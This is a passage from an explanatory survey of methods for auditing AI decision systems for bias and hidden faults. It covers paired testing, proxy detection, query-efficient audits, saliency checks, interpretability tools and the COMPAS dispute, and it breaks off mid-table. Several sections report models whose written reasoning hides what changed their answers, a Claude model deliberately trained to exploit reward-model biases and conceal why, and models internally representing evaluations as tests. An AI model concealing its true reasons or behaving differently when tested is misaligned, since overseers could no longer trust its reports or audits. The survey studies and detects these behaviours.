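In paired testing, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as gender. The auditor therefore does not have to allow for differences in income or debt between real men and women. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair in which it approves the man and refuses the woman proves that gender affected the result for that profile. The auditor needs many pairs to learn how often this happens.

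Economists have long tested employers by sending out CVs that differ only in the name. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models that make decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each invented profile appears under six names, chosen to suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to separate the effect of the name from random variation. With six random scores, the gap between the highest and lowest is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two random scores. An early draft of the study compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the six names with the gap between two runs of the same prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, which looked like substantial discrimination but was close to what would appear even if the names had no effect.

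With the comparison corrected, the results from 7,909 decisions by four models were mixed. In four of the hiring tests, scores varied with the names more consistently than chance would explain, and names suggesting White men scored lowest. The effect was small, at most about a third of the standard deviation between repeated calls. Two other tests had wide spreads but no consistent order among the groups. Morla and colleagues draw no general conclusion about language models from this. They also note that names suggest social class as well as race, so a paired test cannot show which one a model responded to.

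Paired testing also misses proxies, inputs that stand in for the attribute. In redlining, American lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes, which closely track race in segregated cities. An auditor who changes only the race on an application will see no change in the model's decision, even if the model refuses far more Black applicants than White ones. Changing the postcode as well doesn't establish whether the model discriminates by proxy, since the postcode may carry legitimate information and other inputs may also be linked to race.

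### Measuring influence through proxies

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence*, offer a way to detect proxies without knowing beforehand which inputs they are. The auditor alters the data as little as possible until race can no longer be predicted from the other inputs, and then runs the same model on the altered data. The influence of race is the resulting loss of accuracy:

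influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

Suppose one input is the typical house price in the applicant's neighbourhood, and the median is $300,000 for one group and $200,000 for the other. The method changes both medians to $250,000 and likewise moves applicants at every other rank to the midpoint between the two groups' prices at that rank. The distribution of prices is then the same in both groups, so the prices no longer reveal which group someone belongs to. Applicants keep their rank within their own group, which preserves much of the other information in the prices.

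Adler and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 numbered items in two classes. Input A was the item's number, B was twice that number, and C was its negative, so each revealed the other two. A simple decision tree learned to classify the items using A alone. The table compares their method with an earlier one that scrambles inputs directly. It shows the share of the tree's answers that stayed the same after each method removed an input:

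| Input removed | Direct method | Indirect method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 53% |
| C | 100% | 53% |

The direct method correctly showed that the tree never used B or C, while the indirect method showed that it depended on information they contained. In a redlining case about a lending model, the indirect result would be more useful, but it would not prove discrimination. If income predicts repayment and also differs between racial groups, the indirect method will count part of income's legitimate effect as the influence of race.

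The method has technical limits too. It alters the other inputs one by one, so a combination of them might still reveal race. The results depend on the data the auditor uses, and for inaccurate models the ranking of inputs can be close to noise.

The auditor also has to be able to run the model. Adler and colleagues could not run COMPAS, the risk program in the *Loomis* case, so they trained two imitations of it on data about Florida defendants. Both matched its risk categories about 63 percent of the time. Removing the influence of race cut one imitation's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the other's by only 6. An auditor could therefore have reached quite different conclusions about COMPAS depending on which imitation they tested.

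### Getting by with fewer queries

Queries cost money, and providers may limit their number, so an auditor may want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But if the auditor runs an ordinary test after each batch and stops at the first significant result, every extra test creates another chance of a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) addresses this problem with a test in which an imaginary sceptic bets against the system's fairness as the results arrive. The test rejects the claim of fairness if her wealth passes a level set in advance.

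*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a different rule with the same aim. After every answer, the auditor compares how well the results so far fit a gap between groups of more than 5 percentage points and how well they fit a gap of 5 points or less. The audit ends when one fits sufficiently better than the other, or after 4,000 queries.

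In tests on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, detecting a gap of about 17 points between men and women took 191 queries on average, while detecting a gap of about 9 points took 2,349. The smaller gap took 708 queries when the auditor could see the model's raw scores instead of only its yes-or-no predictions, but that version tests for a gap in average scores, not in decisions.

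Stopping early also made the audit less reliable. For the 9-point gap, the sequential test found the violation in 75 percent of runs and reached no conclusion in the rest, while a test that always used 4,000 queries was right every time. When the auditor compared only men and women who actually earned more than $50,000, 70 to 80 percent of runs were inconclusive for gaps of about 8 points. If a regulator sets a limit of 5 points, audits of systems slightly above it will probably require many queries or be inconclusive.

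A second way to save queries is to choose the most informative inputs. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, train two small stand-in models to agree closely with the audited model's answers so far. One is trained to make the gap between groups as large as those answers allow, and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between their two gaps. The auditor then queries the audited model on the inputs where the stand-ins disagree most.

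They measure the gap in ranking quality, for instance how reliably a filter scores hateful comments above harmless ones. On a filter in which the researchers had planted a severe bias, their method needed 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. The gain was smaller on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI language model that matched short biographies to occupations. There the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748, and to get within 0.05 it needed 148 instead of 212. It did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries.

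Hartmann and colleagues argue that auditors should usually report the range of gaps still possible instead of a pass or a fail, and that a regulator should find a violation only if the whole range lies above the legal limit. This is sensible, particularly near the limit, where a verdict may depend on which cases the auditor drew. But the range's accuracy depends on how well small models imitate the audited one, and the range missed the true gap more often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs greatly from them.

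### How much access is enough

Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum needed for a meaningful audit. Training data, training methods and a model's general design are valuable to an auditor, but they are not enough to establish how the finished model behaves. Querying the model provides evidence about that specific model. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and the same test works on any model that takes the same kind of input, however it works internally.

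Casper and colleagues think black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess where problems might lie. With white-box access, they can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use this to search for failures systematically.

Internal access may also help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. No number of even-handed answers to test queries can rule this out. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the chatbot's internal activity would be stronger evidence that it will not adapt its answers this way, though methods for reading that activity are still imperfect.

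The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always enough, and Casper and colleagues accept that it is useful. They differ over how much more access auditors should normally get. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit required of many companies cannot be tailored to the internals of every system. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever the public needs closer scrutiny. To protect trade secrets, they suggest that auditors work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do, or analyze the model remotely without being able to copy it.

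Whether outside testing is enough depends largely on the claim under investigation. A few thousand realistic queries are usually enough to check whether a bank's approval rates for men and women differ by more than 5 percentage points, and the model's parameters would add little. But queries can't establish that a model never behaves in a certain way unless the auditor can try every possible input.

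Querying a model cannot answer some questions, such as whether its owner knew about a flaw. Two banks might use identical models that are unfair to women. One tested its model carefully before launch but could not have recognised the problem at the time. The other found the problem and hid the report. Both models return the same answer to every query, so an auditor with only black-box access cannot tell the careful bank from the dishonest one.

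Testing a model from outside also cannot show what caused a fault or whether it was intended, since a coding error, an unrepresentative set of past borrowers and a deliberate choice could all produce identical outputs. Casper and colleagues recommend outside-the-box access for such questions, and Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box audits do not reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

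### When the provider may not be honest

The calculations so far assume that the auditor sees the model's normal behaviour, but a provider may give an auditor different answers from those it gives customers. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) ask what an audit can still guarantee if the provider has to stand by its answers only for the exact inputs the auditor tried.

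The guarantee depends on the model's capacity, which is the number of different patterns of answers that type of model can produce. In a simple linear model, each answer limits what the others can be. If the model refuses an applicant with $20,000 of debt and approves an otherwise identical one with $10,000, it must also refuse one with $30,000. If a model has enough capacity to produce any pattern, an auditor who sees its answer for one applicant can't be certain of its answer for the next.

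For models of this kind, Godinot and colleagues prove that no strategy for choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling. The difference between two groups' approval rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. After the audit, the width of the range that remains possible is:

2 − (share of group 1 tested + share of group 2 tested)

If the auditor tests a tenth of all possible applicants in each group, the remaining width is 1.8, so the audit has ruled out very little. The paper proves a similar result for models that can fit any training set up to a certain size and still predict well on other data, which it describes as typical of the large models now in use.

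This is a worst case. If the provider is honest, a random sample of a few hundred people per group still gives a good estimate of the gap. But the audit can't guarantee that estimate if the provider is dishonest, and choosing queries cleverly is then no more secure than choosing them at random. In experiments on three datasets, the range of gaps still possible after an audit generally grew with the model's capacity. On the two larger datasets, that range stayed narrow for linear models, but on one of them it covered almost the full possible range for some models built from decision trees.

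Cleverer queries therefore cannot make up for a lack of trust in the provider. The auditor needs other evidence that the audited model is the one applied to customers, such as published fingerprints and replays of past decisions, and black-box access alone is not enough to obtain it.

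## Experiments on models with known faults

When an audit finds nothing wrong with a bank's model, either the model is sound or the audit missed a fault. Nobody can tell which for a model in ordinary use, because nobody knows all its faults. Researchers therefore test an inspection method by building a fault into a model and checking whether the method finds it. They also apply the method to a sound model to check for false alarms.

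How often a method flags sound models matters as well as how often it misses faulty ones. Suppose a method flags 80 percent of faulty models and 20 percent of sound ones. If 50 out of 1,000 lending models are faulty, it flags 40 of those and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 230 flagged models, about 17 percent, are then faulty.

### Heat maps that ignored the model

Much of the early work was on image models. People often explain these models' outputs with saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a model has learned. They erased that learning, rather than planting one fault, and checked whether the maps changed.

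They did this in two ways. First, they replaced the parameters of a trained network with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on the shuffled data. This network memorised over 95 percent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a heat map of a CT scan looks the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

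Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps looked convincing because they mostly traced the outlines of objects. A simple edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produced very similar pictures. GradCAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel.

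Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, but the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, had become meaningless. The outline survives because the method multiplies a measure of sensitivity by the pixel's value. Pixels in a black background have a value of zero, so they score zero whatever the network has learned, and the shape in the foreground stands out. An auditor judging by eye could easily have accepted the map even though the network had been damaged.

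Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map that changes with the model may still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Tags, stripes and blurs

A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. To test whether explanations would reveal this kind of reliance, they planted three spurious signals in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In one task, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age.

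They then checked that the network had the fault by taking images it did not assign to the youngest group, adding the tag, and counting how many switched to that group. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85 percent switched, and as sound if fewer than 10 percent did for every signal and every group.

The study tested three types of explanation. Feature attribution produced heat maps. A concept activation method, TCAV, measured how much the output depended on a concept the user defined with example images. The third type used influence functions to rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

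To score the heat maps, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity on which identical images get 1 and unrelated ones get almost 0. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag in the bone-age task:

| Comparison | Desirable result | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
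|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of the same untagged image | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

An engineer who already suspects the tag and chooses a tagged image will see it highlighted on the map (first row). This is weak evidence that the network relies on the tag, because the maps also highlight it when the network ignores it (third row). An engineer could therefore reject a network for a fault it doesn't have.

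The second row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. For three of the four methods, however, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. This difference is hard to use because an engineer normally has no second network for comparison, and two sound networks may also produce different maps.

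The other types of explanation also depended on prior suspicion. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it produced no false positives, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. The ranking of training images revealed a signal only when the researchers began with a test image containing it.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge networks that identify dog breeds. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings:

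| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the three explanations led people to reject the faulty network, although all three lowered its rating from 4 to 3. With a warning, only TCAV led them to reject it. The warning alone made people more suspicious of the sound network but not of the faulty one.

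### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, got a more favourable result by replacing the human judge with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell faulty from sound, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

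| Image set and planted signal | Heat maps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, small square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Flat shapes, random noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 3D shapes, small square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| 3D shapes, random noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

For the 3D shapes, heat maps almost always revealed which networks were faulty, even when the image did not contain the signal and belonged to a category in which the signal had never appeared. People looking at these maps would see nothing unusual, so the maps contained more information about the fault than a human reader could extract.

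Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores in the earlier study. They made heat maps out of pure noise and scored them with both their classifier and the similarity measure. The classifier got 51 percent, which correctly indicated that the maps were useless. The similarity scores were between 0.96 and 1, almost the same as for ideal heat maps, so a reader could not have used them to tell the two apart.

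The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same planted signal, whereas an engineer inspecting a single network for an unknown fault has no such examples. A regulator could perhaps train a classifier to detect a common, well-understood fault, but the classifier might not recognise a fault that nobody had thought of.

### People looking for discrimination

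A discriminatory lending model is harder to judge than an X-ray network that relies on a hospital tag, because the input at fault may look reasonable. Navita Goyal and colleagues (2024) showed people predictions from biased models, some of which used a protected attribute directly and others a proxy for it. Explanations helped people notice direct bias but not bias through a proxy, and in both cases the explanations tended to make people agree more with the biased predictions. Telling participants that the model was biased, or how the proxy was linked to the protected attribute, helped when the bias came through a proxy.

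An explanation that lists "postcode" as the main reason for a refusal could be accurate and still not alert a reader to possible racial bias if they don't know which groups live where. An examiner who has the applicants' race on file can instead calculate approval rates by group, which doesn't require anyone to recognise postcode as a proxy for race.

### A language model's stated reasons

A language model used to screen job applicants can write out its reasoning before it gives a score, and this reasoning appears to explain the score. Researchers test whether such reasoning mentions what influenced the answer by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to the hinted one, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

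Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased multiple-choice questions in two ways. In some tests, every example before the question had (A) as its correct answer. In others, the user suggested an answer, and when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 of the models' explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned it. The others gave plausible arguments for a wrong answer.

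Models trained specifically to reason at length did better, but still usually failed to disclose what had changed their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) planted six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

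These models are old, but newer ones may be harder to check in this way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to the same update, OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

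Written reasoning is probably more informative when a task is too long for the model to complete without it, because the model then has to write out the intermediate steps. A model can score a CV without doing so, and the name of a college can change the score without appearing in the reasoning. If a bank or employer keeps that reasoning as its record of why it rejected someone, the record may be a rationalisation.

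### Hiring tests with realistic detail

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested this for hiring. They gave language models CVs that suggested applicants of different races or genders, and asked which applicants should get an interview. In a simplified version of the task, a simple instruction not to discriminate removed the disparities. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

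With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and the instruction no longer removed the gaps. The gaps favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The models could also infer race from subtler clues such as an applicant's college, and nothing in their written reasoning indicated that this had affected the decision.

Changing the models' internal activity worked better than instructing them. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared activations for different groups to find a direction in those numbers that tracked race or gender, and then gave every applicant the same neutral position along it. In simplified form:

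h′ = h − (h · u)u + mu

Here *h* is the original activation, *u* is the direction (with length 1), and *m* is the neutral position. If applications suggesting a man have an average position of 3 along *u* and those suggesting a woman have an average of −1, the neutral position is 1, and every application gets that value. The rest of the activation stays the same. This edit usually reduced the gap in interview rates to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5, with little loss of ability on other tasks.

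If removing information about gender makes a gap disappear, the model was probably using that information, although the direction removed may carry other information too. The method requires white-box access, so an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet cannot apply it.

Morla and colleagues, whose paired tests with names found small effects in hiring, conclude from this work that the context in a test limits how informative a measured disparity can be. Their own profiles contained little context. However, they planted a large bias to check that their benchmark would detect it, so its null results are more credible as evidence against large effects than against small ones.

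They also expected that asking a model to do more before deciding would increase any disparity. They compared a direct decision with versions in which the model had to reason step by step, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or indicate whether it needed more information. The expected pattern did not appear. But each version was a single request to the model, so the result may not apply to systems in which several models exchange messages or use real tools.

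The direction of bias also varies between studies. Morla and colleagues cite one test with about 361,000 CVs in which the direction differed from case to case, and another in which names suggesting Black women led to the least favourable advice. An employer therefore cannot assume that a result from someone else's test applies to its own prompt.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) planted an objective in a model, rather than a signal or a hint as in the earlier experiments, and asked teams of auditors to discover it. During training, a separate program called a reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in reward models.

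The researchers trained the model in two stages. First they trained it on invented documents about a study, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Then they trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. They used the other five to test whether it had learned the general objective or only a list of habits, and it acted on those five too.

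Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This supports the view that black-box access is not enough for such questions, but four teams are a small sample. Because the fourth team lacked both the parameters and the data, the result also doesn't show which of these accounted for the other teams' success.

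Later work suggests that the data mattered a great deal. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave the task to an AI agent, which found the objective in 13 percent of single investigations and in 42 percent when a second agent combined the findings of many investigations. One of its tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into recurring features. The agent could succeed if the autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents, but not if the autoencoder had been trained only on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

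Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried a tool that does not depend on seeing those documents. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the second tries to recover the activation from that paragraph alone. The researchers train both to minimise the average error:

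L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The first model describes an activation in text, and the second model reconstructs the activation from that text. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate. The trained models recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers start both models on ordinary summaries to keep the text readable, and they check its content separately. In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about someone who sees a carrot and grabs it. Before the model began the second line, the text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activations by the difference. The rhyme changed to match in about half the attempts.

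For the audit, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used different sets of tools to investigate a model with the planted objective. With the new tool, the agent could find the objective without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found text describing this as a known bias of reward models. The tool also improved results for agents with access to all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case.

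Agents with only the data from the first stage did better than agents with all the data, because those with all of it tended to search the later data and overlook the invented documents. The new tool helped agents discover the objective but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

This result calls for some caution because Anthropic developed the tool, the faulty model and the test, and another Claude model graded the reports. Before the grading, two of the researchers adjusted the grader's instructions to match their own judgement on 22 of the reports. They also added a clause giving credit for evidence from a model's internals, which is the kind the new tool provides. The clause is reasonable, since the old instructions undervalued such evidence, but independent graders would make the comparison more convincing.

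The tool also invents details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points in the text. An investigator can use the descriptions as leads, but they would be poor evidence in court without independent confirmation.

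### When a model recognises a test

A provider might give auditors special treatment, but a language model could also behave differently during an audit on its own if its activity represents the situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same tool to look for such representations in 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 points in each response and checked whether the tool's descriptions at any of them mentioned an evaluation.

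This happened in 4 percent of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. There were two such cases, and in both the user was designing an evaluation. The rate exceeded 5 percent in ten of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. When the researchers rewrote the questions of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests, the rate fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

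These percentages give an auditor a practical reason to use real or very realistic applications instead of obviously artificial questions. They do not measure how strongly the model represents a test, and they do not establish that it behaved differently as a result.

### How much of a model people can understand

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main protection.

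Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A lender that promised a regulator a full mechanical explanation of a large language model would therefore be promising something that two of the best-equipped laboratories cannot currently deliver.

Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because of InceptionV1, an image network in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames InceptionV1's design.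 Ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data.

He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, an auditor who can read each neuron still has to work out how millions of them combined to reject one applicant.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models people can read. Her first argument is close to Babic and Cohen's later objection that a simpler imitation of a model must be wrong somewhere. If the imitation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, one person in ten gets an explanation that does not fit the decision made about them.

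Her second argument is that readable models often cost nothing in accuracy. When the data consist of a moderate number of meaningful variables, such as income, age and number of previous convictions, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
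2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A computer derived this list from past cases, and the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret program in the *Loomis* case, which may use more than 130 items of information. Defendants could apply the list themselves and immediately notice if the court had the wrong number of offences. They could also see that it treats young men more harshly than young women. The court would have to decide whether that is acceptable, but if the score were secret, it might not know to consider the question.

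In lending, the evidence comes from a 2018 competition based on data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, and found that it predicted repayment about as well as the opaque methods the team had tried.

These comparisons are strong evidence against assuming that a bank or court needs an opaque model, but they do not show that a readable one will always do as well. Models that are equally accurate on one dataset may not be on another, and a lender with millions of customers might care about a difference too small for a competition to detect. A simple formula also does not help applicants if it has hundreds of variables or the company keeps it secret.

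The argument is weakest for images, sound and free text, where a single pixel or word means little alone. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that support each classification by showing similar parts of training images, and these are almost as accurate as ordinary networks. But people may not be able to follow how the network measures similarity. No readable model can match the abilities of language models that read CVs or answer questions. An employer can, however, avoid the problem by using the language model only to extract facts, such as years of experience, and then applying a published scoring rule to them. Someone can check each extracted fact against the CV.

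### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. In the 2022 study of spurious signals, a network counted as faulty only if the signal changed its answer more than 85 percent of the time. Networks between 10 and 85 percent counted as neither faulty nor sound. A real lending model may rely moderately on an applicant's postcode, along with a dozen other inputs that each reveal a little about race but are also legitimate evidence of risk. No one could draw the correct heat map for such a model to score explanations against.

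Unlike many real faults, the planted objective in Anthropic's audits was described and named in documents the model had been trained on, and the most useful clues were descriptions that used this name. A lending model that penalises people who have recently moved has not been trained on any description of that fault. The auditors also had good reason to keep looking because they knew they were taking part in an exercise, whereas a bank's auditor may stop after a few days, believing there is nothing to find.

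The same tool has helped explain at least one fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. Descriptions of the model's activity suggested that it had treated the user as a native speaker of that language well before it began to answer. In one case the word "vodka" looked like a possible trigger, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to search the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

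This is close to what someone investigating a refused loan would want, since it connects an odd output to a correctable mistake in the training data. Anthropic could confirm the lead because it had the model, the data and the engineers, and because an answer in Russian to an English question is obviously wrong, whereas a wrongly refused loan looks like any other refusal. There is also no success rate, because the researchers can count the natural faults they have traced but not those they have missed.

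## Audits of deployed systems in courts, health care and lending

Auditors of a system that courts or lenders already use have to infer its faults from whatever records they can get. Three audits of American systems used very different records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains how the non-profit newsroom used public records to study COMPAS, the secret risk score in the *Loomis* case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used a hospital's records on a score that helps choose patients for extra care. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) used data from an online lending platform, which it does not name.

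| | Court risk scores | Health care scores | Loan prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Sheriff's office and other public records | A hospital that used the score | The lending platform |
| Model's inputs | Some, rebuilt from public records | Yes | Yes |
| Model's scores | Yes | Yes | Withheld |
| Later outcomes | New arrests | Diagnoses, test results and costs | Repayments |
| How far the audit traced the gap | To unequal errors, but not to their cause | To what the model predicted | Probably to misjudged risk, but not to the reason for it |

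### Whom COMPAS got wrong

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, turns a questionnaire and a defendant's criminal record into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office. Its reporters kept the pretrial cases and searched court records for later offences, matching people by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75 percent of 400 randomly selected cases. They counted someone as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, excluding minor matters such as traffic tickets. Under this definition, 7,214 people had enough follow-up. The reporters classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

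| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: of those who did not reoffend, the share rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: of those who reoffended, the share rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value: of those rated higher risk, the share who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

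COMPAS was right about equally often for Black and White defendants, but its mistakes tended to hurt Black defendants and favour White ones. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher-risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. About six in ten people with a higher-risk rating reoffended in either group, so the rating meant nearly the same thing for everyone. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this standard predictive parity. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Flores and colleagues, instead tested calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS roughly met that standard too.

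Northpointe and ProPublica used different measures to describe the same people. Northpointe reported how likely defendants with high scores were to reoffend, which is what a judge who sees a high score wants to know. A defendant who would not have reoffended is more concerned with the chance of being given a high score, which ProPublica measured.

### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both standards when one group reoffends more often than the other. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let FPR, FNR and PPV stand for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly rates *p*N(1 − FNR) reoffenders as high risk. For each of them, it also gives that rating to (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. Dividing these false alarms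 by the (1 − *p*)N people who do not reoffend gives:

FPR = [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ (1 − PPV) / PPV ] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
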